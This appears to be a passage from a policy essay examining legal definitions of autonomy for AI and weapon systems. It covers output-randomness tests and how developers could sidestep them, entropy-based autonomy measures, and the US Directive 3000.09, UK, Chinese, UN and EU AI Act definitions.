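The main drawback for a developer that runs its own model is slower output. On the figures from Xin and colleagues, each token may take 4% to 17% longer to generate. Whether companies would accept that delay depends on what the rule demands. Many would accept it to avoid a year of compulsory testing, but few would do so to avoid filing a form.

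Companies that rent a model may be unable to switch off this variation. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study on finding patient details in medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting, so the researchers could not enforce greedy decoding. The output test would thus favour large developers, which control the whole system, over small firms that build on their models.

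A law that pushes developers towards repeatable systems has some merit, because investigators can replay those systems' accidents. But lawmakers can get the same benefit by requiring developers to record the seed, the inputs and the software version. Ease of investigation is a weak reason to exempt a system from the rules altogether.

### Testing the probabilities instead

A drafter might try to prevent this evasion by testing the probabilities behind the output instead of the output itself. Copies A and B assign the same probabilities to the same candidate tokens, whatever seed they use. A law that classified systems by whether they give substantial probability to more than one option would therefore put both copies in the same class.

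Measuring probabilities would defeat the fixed seed, but a developer could still evade the test by changing the temperature. If the law measures probabilities at the temperature in use, the developer can set T to zero, which gives the leading token a probability of 1. If the law always measures at T = 1, the developer can rescale the scores. Multiplying scores of 2, 1 and 0 by ten raises the first token's probability at T = 1 from 0.67 to more than 0.9999. Running the model at T = 10 then restores the original probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model behaves exactly as before, although the inspector measures almost no variation at T = 1.

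The law could close that loophole too, by covering any system that gives more than one option a probability above zero at some temperature, but it would then no longer spare harmless systems. The exponential of a score is always greater than zero, so the law would cover every program that uses the formula, including a spam filter that chooses between "spam" and "not spam".

Even accurate token probabilities don't measure how much an agent's actions vary. An agent may be equally likely to open its message with "Sure" or "Certainly" and still book the same flight every time. Another may have one nearly certain choice for each token and yet make very different bookings from run to run, because a task can take several thousand tokens. If the likeliest token had a 99.9% chance of being chosen at each step, the chance of choosing it at all 3,000 steps would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A regulator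 needs the probability of each booking, and the practical way to estimate that is to run the agent many times with different seeds.

The inspector would also need access to the model's scores, or at least permission to vary the seed, so the test would no longer be easy to apply.

### Method instead of setting

Defenders of Cummings's distinction can reply that these objections apply only to a careless version of it. On their view, a system is autonomous because it reasons by guessing, and varying output is only a common symptom. A weather forecaster who always announces the likeliest weather is still forecasting. Similarly, a language model at temperature zero still chooses among possibilities by estimating which is best, and no setting for the seed or the batch changes that. Cummings's 2019 definition supports this reading because it leaves out varying output.

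The reply deals with evasion, because copies A and B now fall in the same class. But it replaces the output test with a test of whether a system decides by estimates drawn from data or by conditions a person wrote. The distinction is useful because it affects how hard the system will be to certify.

However, an inspector could no longer settle the question by running the system twice, and would have to study its design. Some designs would be hard to classify. For example, a program that closes a stadium roof when the forecast chance of rain exceeds 50% follows a written rule, but the rule depends on an estimate. The credit-scoring model would now count as autonomous if its score estimates the chance of default.

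A test based on how a system works also doesn't measure what the system is allowed to do with its guesses. If the company stopped the travel-booking agent from making payments, so that it could only suggest an itinerary, the agent would reason exactly as before and still be just as autonomous in law.

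## Whether random, unpredictable and autonomous mean the same thing

A machine can be random, unpredictable or autonomous without being either of the other two. Bächle observes in *The age of machine autonomy?* that people commonly call a computer system autonomous if it can operate in ways that nobody foresees. This usage makes the output test seem natural, because random choices are hard to foresee.

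### Randomness without autonomy

The slot machine from the earlier examples may be deterministic, because a program with a stored number can produce its symbols. Suppose the manufacturer replaces that program with a chip that measures truly random electrical noise. The machine is now nondeterministic in the strict sense, and an inspector can no longer make the symbols repeat by resetting it. But it can still only display symbols and pay out.

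A randomised sorting program gives the same result whatever random choices it makes. To put a list of names in alphabetical order, it picks one name at random and moves the earlier names to one side and the later names to the other. It repeats this within each group until no group has more than one name. The random picks help it avoid slow cases. If it always picked the first name in a group, a list of 1,000 names already in order would take 499,500 comparisons, because each pick would split off only one name. With random picks, the average is about 11,000, whatever the starting order.

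The program takes different steps each time, but the finished list is always the same. Under the output test, the program counts as automated if "output" means only the list, and as autonomous if "output" includes the time taken. A drafter would therefore have to define the output as carefully as the internal state.

### Autonomy without randomness

A theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions over time, shows that a machine can often choose its actions as well as possible without randomness. At each step the machine is in some state and picks an action, which together determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. If there are finitely many states and actions, and a reward's value shrinks by a fixed proportion with each step of delay, then at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning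 that it always picks the same action in the same state.

Take a solar-powered lawnmower with two states, full battery and low battery. With a full battery it mows 19 square metres in an hour, which leaves the battery low. With a low battery it can rest for an hour and recharge, or mow 8 square metres using whatever power the panel supplies, which leaves the battery low. Each hour's mowing counts for 90% as much as the previous hour's. If the mower always rests when the battery is low, the total values of starting in each state are

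V_full = 19 + 0.9 × V_low

V_low = 0 + 0.9 × V_full

which gives V_full = 100 and V_low = 90. If it never rests, a low battery is worth only 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. If it tosses a fair coin each time, a low battery is worth about 86.6.

When the battery is low, no other mixture of mowing and resting can beat resting. Mowing once and then returning to the best policy is worth 8 + 0.9 × 90 = 89, compared with 90 for resting. A mower that sometimes mows and sometimes rests gets a weighted average of 89 and 90, which can't exceed 90. The same reasoning applies in every state of every such problem, because an average of several options is never better than the best of them. It also applies when the surroundings are random, such as when clouds sometimes stop the battery from charging.

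This mower could run all summer without instructions, choosing each hour whether to mow or rest. If its owner set it to choose at random whenever the battery was low, it would cut less grass, but the output test would reclassify it from automated to autonomous.

The theorem assumes that the machine can tell which state it is in and that nobody is planning against it. The game of matching pennies shows why an opponent matters. Two players each show a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p. If the second player knows p, the first can be sure of winning only

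min(p, 1 − p)

of the rounds, the smaller of the two probabilities. This is largest, at one half, when p = 0.5. A first player who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices. A security robot that guards two gates faces the same problem, since a burglar who learns its timetable will go to the other gate.

Even so, the robot needs only choices that the burglar cannot predict, and a program can calculate those from a secret seed without physical randomness. The multiply-and-add machine described earlier would be a poor generator because its stored number can take only 16 values, so it repeats itself after at most 16 patrols. With a better generator, the burglar could not predict the patrols, but an inspector who knew the seed could replay every one and find the robot deterministic.

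### Unpredictability without randomness

Deterministic systems can be unpredictable and nondeterministic ones predictable, according to Reid, in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, a presentation by a scientist at Australia's defence research agency. One of the simplest examples of the first kind is the rule

x_next = 4x(1 − x)

which turns any number between 0 and 1 into another. Suppose one person applies it repeatedly starting from 0.2, and another starts from 0.200001.

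| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.200001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 18 | 0.232 | 0.544 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.031 |

After ten steps the two paths still nearly agree, but after twenty they are unrelated. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.2 on the same computer will get the first column every time. But the gap roughly doubles at each step on average, so over twenty steps it grows about a millionfold. Predicting another twenty steps would require measuring the starting number about a million times more precisely. Mathematicians call such behaviour chaotic.

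Image classifiers can be just as sensitive. A very simple one might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, add up the results, and report a tank if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a picture of a tank scores 0.6. Darkening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightening the others by the same amount lowers the total by only 0.0001 per pixel, but by 1 altogether. The score falls to −0.4, so the classifier misses the tank every time it is given the altered picture, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Real classifiers are more complicated, but researchers have fooled many of them in much the same way.

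This kind of failure can occur without anyone tampering with the picture. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It attributes unpredictable behaviour in combat to how hard such systems are for operators to understand and audit, which does not depend on whether the systems make random draws.

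Random systems can also be predictable over many trials. Nobody can predict the result of the next press of the slot machine, but if it pays out on 10% of presses, the casino can expect about 1,000 payouts from 10,000 presses. About 95% of the time, the actual number will be within 60 of that.

Reid instead locates the unpredictability in a machine's surroundings. On this view, a machine is autonomous only as far as it can cope with events that nobody predicted, and one that needs rescuing whenever something unexpected happens is merely automated. This is close to Cummings's idea that autonomy begins in situations that written rules don't cover. But Reid also concluded that no deployable system was autonomous in this sense, so a law that used Reid's standard would have covered none of them.

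### Measuring autonomy in bits

A few researchers have tried to define autonomy mathematically. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made a tentative proposal based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities p_i, its entropy is

H = −sum_i p_i log2(p_i)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let S_now and S_next be a system's present and next states, and E the history of its environment. In the form used by Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, autonomy is

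A = H(S_next | E) − H(S_next | S_now, E)

where the bar means "given that we know". The first term measures how far the environment leaves the system's next state open. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this non-heteronomy. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the system's own present state. A system scores highly if its environment doesn't settle what it does next but its own past does.

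Each of the following devices has two states. All but the first are equally likely to be in either state at a given moment, regardless of what happens around them.

| Device | First term | Second term | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp that copies a wall switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin tossed afresh at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp that blinks on and off by itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blinking lamp that fails to change 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

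The coin, a random generator, scores no higher than the lamp that obeys the switch. Its environment doesn't control it, but neither does its own past. Adding randomness to the blinking lamp lowers that lamp's score. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) proposes a second measure, which depends on how much a variable's past helps to predict its future. The coin would score zero on it, because earlier tosses don't help to predict later ones.

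The formula still gives the output test some support, because the measure needs some uncertainty to begin with and chance can supply it. If every blinking lamp left the factory switched on and kept perfect time, an observer could work out a lamp's state at any moment, so both terms would be zero and so would its score. A lamp that is set to on or off by a single coin toss at installation, and then stays that way permanently, scores 1 bit. But it scores 1 because it keeps the result, and a lamp set by a new toss every second would score 0.

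The measure is also too fragile for a statute. For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed leaving the environment out, which gives

A* = H(S_next) − H(S_next | S_now)

Suppose someone presses the light button from earlier, which turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on, in a random half of all seconds. If we know only whether the light is on now, we can't predict its state in the next second better than chance, so A* = 0. But if we know about the presses, also knowing the light's present state lets us predict the next one exactly, so A = 1. The light gets the lowest possible score on one version and the highest on the other. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses the same logical function as its standard example of a case where neither the system nor its environment predicts much alone.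 The 2008 proposal itself describes such cases as a problem.

Albantakis adds that scores calculated from observed behaviour depend on the surroundings where the system is observed, so they aren't properties of the system itself. A blinking lamp can get the maximum score, so the measure doesn't track danger. It is useful here as evidence about the concept, because it shows that a serious attempt to formalise autonomy can treat randomness as reducing autonomy.

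### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

Defenders of the output test could propose regulating unpredictability instead of randomness. The best-known proposal of this kind is from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. ICRC (2021) called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it described as those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

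In its view, every autonomous weapon is partly unpredictable because the user doesn't choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. This is true even of a mine, which is deterministic. Machine learning adds to the unpredictability, because people may be unable to understand how the software selects targets, and the software may change its targeting during use. The argument, which contains no mention of random draws, rests on the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, since a commander who can't anticipate what will trigger a strike can't limit its effects as the law requires.

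The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) repeats the call and states that commanders, before activating a weapon, must judge whether each strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it will be active. According to the paper, this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

The air-defence gun shows what those limits achieve. On a warship far from any shipping lane or air route, the crew can be fairly sure that anything the gun fires at will be a missile. Near an airport, they would have much less reason to be sure. The gun runs the same program in both places, so the output test gives the same result for both.

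The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced Arthur Holland Michel's study *The Black Box, Unlocked* in *Mystery Machines* (2020), which noted that there was still "significant ambiguity" about what predictability means and how anyone could measure or enforce the right amount of it. A later summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that predictability is neither fixed nor universally measurable. It depends on the environment and on how well the people involved understand the system.

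Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues raise a related difficulty for the Red Cross in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, which is hard to set. They also think a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if its effects were negligible. They would treat predictability as one factor in a wider risk assessment, along with others such as the weapon's explosive power and the number of civilians nearby.

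### To whom, about what and for how long

Entropy also helps to separate unpredictability from nondeterminism. Let Y be an outcome that somebody wants to predict, and K what that person knows. The outcome's unpredictability to them is

H(Y | K)

The output test, by contrast, concerns H(y | x, s), the uncertainty left for someone who knows the input and everything stored in the machine. Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so an output that is uncertain to this person is at least as uncertain to an operator who knows less. The reverse doesn't follow, because an operator may be unable to predict a deterministic machine.

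The formula also assumes that observers can work out everything that follows from what they know. Someone with the full code of a deterministic chess program could in theory calculate its next move by hand, but this might take longer than a lifetime. A rule about predictability has to allow for the time and computing power that operators actually have.

Chess also shows that a system can be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. A club player can't reliably foresee a strong program's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as the program. But the player can predict with near certainty who will win. Similarly, the user of the travel-booking agent may have no idea which flight it will choose, but can be sure that it won't overspend if the bank refuses any payment above 300 euros. Blanchard and colleagues point out more generally that a machine's hardware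 and software limit what it can do, however unpredictable it is within those limits. A developer can often use such limits to make the dangerous outcomes predictable without changing the random draws.

Predictions also become less accurate further into the future. The chaotic rule is easy to predict for five steps but practically impossible to predict after twenty, and a commander can say much more about what a weapon will encounter in the next ten minutes than in the next month. This is one reason the ICRC wants limits on how long autonomous weapons may operate.

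A usable rule would therefore have to specify who must make the prediction, what they must predict and over what period. It might require a trained operator to list, before launch, every kind of object that a weapon could strike in the next hour. Inspectors could check this by having operators write down their predictions before a series of trials and then counting the errors. This would take more work than sending the same input twice, but developers could not use the seed to evade it, because copies A and B of the booking agent are equally unpredictable to their customers.

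The choice of observer would still give manufacturers some room for evasion, since they could ask for their own engineers to make the predictions. A more serious weakness is that predictable machines can do terrible harm. For example, a weapon that destroys every vehicle within a kilometre is easy to predict. The ICRC considers predictability, but it also asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest by target, place, duration and human supervision.

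### Which worries need real chance

Most of the worries behind the output test are about unpredictability, but a few depend on real randomness or on a hidden part of the state that has the same effect.

| Worry | Does it need real randomness? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes a test and then fails on the same input | Yes | Many runs of each test |
| Investigators can't reproduce an accident | Yes, unless the records are incomplete | Recording the seed, state and inputs |
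| Two identical applicants get different decisions | Yes | A fixed seed, or a rule for settling close cases |
| The maker can't list everything the system might do | No | Limits on what it is able to do |
| The operator can't tell what a weapon will hit | No | Limits on area, duration and targets |
| The maker says that nobody could have foreseen the harm | No | Liability that doesn't depend on foresight |

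The difficulty of testing is the strongest argument for the output test, but switching off the randomness solves less of the problem than one might expect. A deterministic car will hardly ever meet exactly the same scene twice, and if its classifier is as sensitive as the one that lost the tank, its failures may be scattered among similar scenes almost as if they were random. An engineer still has to run many tests, using different scenes rather than different random seeds.

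Spazian and colleagues make a point about foreseeability much like the earlier objection from negligence law, and theirs also covers deterministic systems. All autonomous systems fail sometimes, and knowing this may be reason enough to anticipate harm, even if no one can say when or how it will happen.

Of the six complaints, only the one about identical applicants is about chance itself. If a lender approves one applicant and rejects another with the same details, the rejected applicant can fairly object that nothing in the two applications explains the difference. That objection has little to do with autonomy, since it would be just as strong if a clerk had decided by tossing a coin.

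## Human involvement as the test in defence policy

US defence policy classifies weapons by who chooses the target, regardless of whether chance affects the weapon's behaviour. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack.

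People can stop an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon before it does unacceptable damage. It still counts as autonomous because it can fire without anyone's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, choose the moment to fire and steer the missile, as long as a person decides what to hit. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so another program can't fill that role.

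None of these definitions mentions randomness or AI, so a weapon that follows fixed rules can qualify as autonomous. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that works much like the example air-defence gun. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Neither weapon needs a random draw or machine learning to work, so the output test would classify both as automated.

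A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile at a particular aircraft has selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its seeker. The Harpy drone is autonomous because its crew chooses only an area and a kind of target, and the drone selects which radar to destroy.

### The case for looking at the choice of target

The laws of war make people responsible for judging whether a target is lawful, and that judgment can go out of date. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A person who selects the bus just before the strike may notice the change. If a weapon selects its own targets, its users have to make the judgment in advance, about objects none of them has seen. The directive's definition marks the point where this happens.

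The definition also doesn't depend on technique. According to Just Security, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. The same definition covers the Harpy, which is some thirty years older and far simpler. A definition based on machine learning, or one written in the 1990s around radar seekers, would have covered only one of the two.

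The directive's test is also harder to evade. The developer of the travel-booking agent could escape the output test by fixing a seed, but fixing a seed in the V2U would leave it autonomous under the directive. To get it reclassified as semi-autonomous, its makers would have to let a person choose the target again. Escaping the rule would then mean giving up the feature that caused concern, which is close to what Heim and Koessler wanted from a threshold.

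However, the definition is a poor guide to how dangerous a weapon is. It puts a gun that shoots at missiles in the same class as a drone that hunts people. The Pentagon deals with this by setting different requirements for different weapons within the class.

### Human judgment and the senior review

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons make sure commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. The directive never defines "appropriate". According to a 2016 US statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the vagueness is deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The standard does not require a person to be in constant control.

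Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further instructions. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators need a display that shows what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

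The label "autonomous" adds a senior review. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different three must approve it again before anyone fields it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. If the weapon uses AI, the officials must also check it against the department's ethical principles for AI. The technique a weapon uses therefore affects how strict the review is, but not which weapons undergo it.

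Several kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attack, if they fire only at equipment ("materiel") and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

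The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed machines. Without the exclusion, its definition would arguably cover mines, since a mine also attacks without further intervention once somebody has armed it.

The example air-defence gun is autonomous and operator-supervised, because its crew can switch it off but doesn't approve each shot. On a crewed warship, where it fires at incoming missiles, it needs no senior review. If an army moved it to a border post and set it to fire at anyone who crossed a line, the gun would need both approvals, because its targets would be people. It would also need them if engineers removed the crew's means of stopping it, even if it still fired only at missiles. The gun's computer could apply its firing rules in the same way in all three cases.

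Like the approach Heim and Koessler recommended for computing power, this arrangement applies a broad filter and then finer distinctions. Those distinctions are open to challenge. Air defence has a strong claim to an exemption, since a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot, but Patriot missile batteries, which do similar work, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's testing and design requirements and go through the ordinary approval process. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

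### One formation or any tank

A weapon remains semi-autonomous even if its operator selects a "specific target group" instead of a single target. Which weapons need review therefore depends on how large and loosely defined such a group can be. If "enemy armour" counted as a group, a drone could search a whole country for tanks and still avoid the review.

Under the directive, a target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, so a general class or model of tank does not count. The Harpy is hard to describe as semi-autonomous because "enemy radars in this area" is a class.

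Human involvement is harder to judge when time passes before a strike. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, and who would be responsible for an unlawful strike if they did.

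Some arithmetic shows how quickly the selection loses its meaning. If a tank can cover open ground at v kilometres an hour, then after t hours it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π(vt)²

At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could travel 10 kilometres during a 20-minute delay, so they could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the area is about 1,257 square kilometres. Any tank the drones find there might belong to the original formation or to another one, or might be a wreck that civilians are stripping for parts. The commander selected a formation, but the drones are now searching an area for a type of vehicle, which is what an autonomous weapon does.

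The Pentagon's directive treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the probability that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. It sets no minimum probability, even for missiles, but the Pentagon could set one and apply it to swarms. Weapons that fell below the minimum would need a new target selection to avoid counting as autonomous.

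### Able to choose, ordered not to

A weapon can be both autonomous and semi-autonomous under the two main definitions. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets on its own, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* for use only against targets an operator has selected.

Anduril's Altius drones may be an example. Just Security reports that they can recognise and track targets on their own and coordinate attacks as a group, and that the company has marketed them as supervised by an operator who can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator decides whether to attack each target the drone finds. On that account, the Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but its design and operating procedures make it a semi-autonomous one.

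A weapon does not need the senior review if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously, even if its software could do so. Before development and again before fielding, the Pentagon requires officials to record whether the weapon is meant to act autonomously. It forbids commanders to use or modify the weapon in ways that were not intended unless they have approval.

The setting matters here because an operator who has to approve each strike can refuse a bad one. The drone is therefore under closer control while the approval procedure lasts, even though this case looks like the loophole in the output test.

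A requirement for human approval may not last long in a war. If the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that has to wait for approval becomes useless, and its commander has a strong reason to let it choose its own targets. If only an order requires the drone to wait, another order can lift that requirement. A more cautious rule would classify weapons by what they can do and exempt only those whose hardware prevents them from firing without approval.

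Intention is also hard to verify from outside. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Just Security notes that some analysts considered the drone fully autonomous because it had apparently attacked retreating forces without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out such strikes. Running the drone's software twice on the same input would not settle the dispute. An inspector would need the software, the logs and the crew's orders, which a government can demand from its own forces but will rarely get from another country's.

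### When AI plans the strike

The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which leaves the status of AI planning tools unclear. Just Security describes a proposal by the company Scale AI for "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would analyse incoming data and offer commanders plans of attack. Just Security adds that in the war in Iran, AI is already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone fires.

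Suppose such a system proposes 600 targets during a ten-hour shift, and one officer must approve or reject each one, with an average of one minute per target. If the officer approves a target and a guided missile then hits it, the missile is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. The planning system may fall outside the directive. Yet the software determines which 600 objects the officer looks at, and perhaps what the officer knows about them.

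Weitzel's warning about confident "recommendations" applies here with more force. The test of human involvement can show that a person took part, but not how much that person contributed. Supporters can reasonably reply that this calls for better approval rules, such as a minimum time for each decision or a requirement that the officer see the original images. But they would then be conceding that the definition of an autonomous weapon won't be enough if the important choices happen before the weapon is used.

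### Washington reconsiders its rules

Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June 2026, in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, the president's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. Just Security wanted clearer guidance on target groups and AI planning, but not a complete rewrite. The 90 days ended in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to use.

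Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into statute, which would stop the Pentagon from abolishing it with a new directive. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to discourage autonomous weapons.

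It would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to give operators adequate data and record how it selected its targets. A separate clause would prohibit using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

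The Phalanx could probably meet most of these requirements, since its crew is on the same ship. Meeting them would be harder for a weapon like the Harpy, at least if it flew beyond radio range. The Senate text would therefore make continuing human supervision close to a condition of using autonomous weapons, which the directive avoids. How close it comes to that depends on how strictly officials read the requirement to allow intervention.

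### British and Chinese alternatives

Britain's older doctrine set a much higher bar, requiring an autonomous machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Neither the Phalanx nor the Harpy understands anyone's intent, so both would count as automated. The definition usefully reserves "autonomous" for machines that would raise new questions about command. But it excludes weapons that already choose their own targets, so a government could pledge never to acquire autonomous weapons and still buy Harpies.

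In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The government refused, partly because it feared that a narrow definition would soon be out of date. It relies instead on general rules, including JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence. JSP 936 applies to systems that use AI, so it can cover a planning tool that isn't a weapon. A gun that runs on fixed rules without AI would appear to fall outside it, although the UK's ordinary legal reviews of weapons would still apply.

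China has proposed the narrowest definition. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal; no human intervenes or controls it at any point in its task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it evolves, learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. The fifth comes closer to covering unpredictable behaviour than any other major power's definition, but the unpredictability comes from learning, and the paper does not mention random output.

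If a weapon must have all five characteristics, hardly any will qualify. The example gun lacks at least three, since its crew can switch it off, it fires only at objects within set limits, and it doesn't learn. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is already illegal. China later presented the five characteristics as marks of unacceptable autonomous weapons. They suit that purpose better, because they describe weapons that states might agree to ban but would be of little use for deciding which weapons need a review.

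### The UN text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In early September 2026, its group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, with the support of 128 countries according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The description, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

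This is close to the US definition, and it too leaves out randomness, learning and AI. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a system can qualify even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without that clarification, a government could argue that people had already selected the gun's targets by setting its speed and range limits.

Properties such as learning and predictability appeared in the drafts as conditions on use. The 2025 text would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft report of July 2026 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes with approval. The drafters used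 human involvement to decide which weapons the rules cover, and the other properties to decide how those weapons must behave. A requirement to test variable systems over many runs would fit easily among the conditions on use.

The agreed description is wider than the American one in one important respect. The 2025 draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, whereas the final wording requires only that the parts operate together. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, a program analyses the data and a weapon attacks. The sensor and weapon used may change from one strike to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which parts make up "the system". The chair of the talks maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. If EJIL: Talk! is right to doubt this, a planning program that sends targets straight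 to armed drones could be part of an autonomous weapon, and might need a legal review as one. A program that sends them to an officer for approval would still fall outside the description.

| Definition | What decides | Air-defence gun | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | Different outputs for the same input | Automated | Automated |
| US directive | Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
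| Older UK doctrine | Understands higher-level intent | Automated | Automated |
| China, 2018 | All five characteristics, including learning | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN experts, 2026 | Capable of lethal attack without intervention by an operator | Covered, if it can hit a crewed aircraft | Covered, if a strike can kill the radar's crew |

The UN description is not yet binding. The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work, and seven countries proposed negotiating rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a report published by the advocacy group Lex International, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the deadline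 as 2028. Because the members decide by consensus, any one of them can block the result or insist on a different definition.

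## Human involvement as the test in the EU AI Act and other civilian rules

Under the US directive, a weapon is autonomous only if it can choose its own targets. The EU AI Act, which exempts purely military systems, has a much lower threshold for autonomy. Under Article 3(1), an AI system must run on a machine, be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and infer how to turn its inputs into outputs. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, interprets autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" but sets no minimum degree.

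The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, of which autonomy is the second. A system fails the autonomy element if people perform every task through manual controls, but almost any other system meets it. Even a system that needs a person to type in every input counts as autonomous if it produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly.

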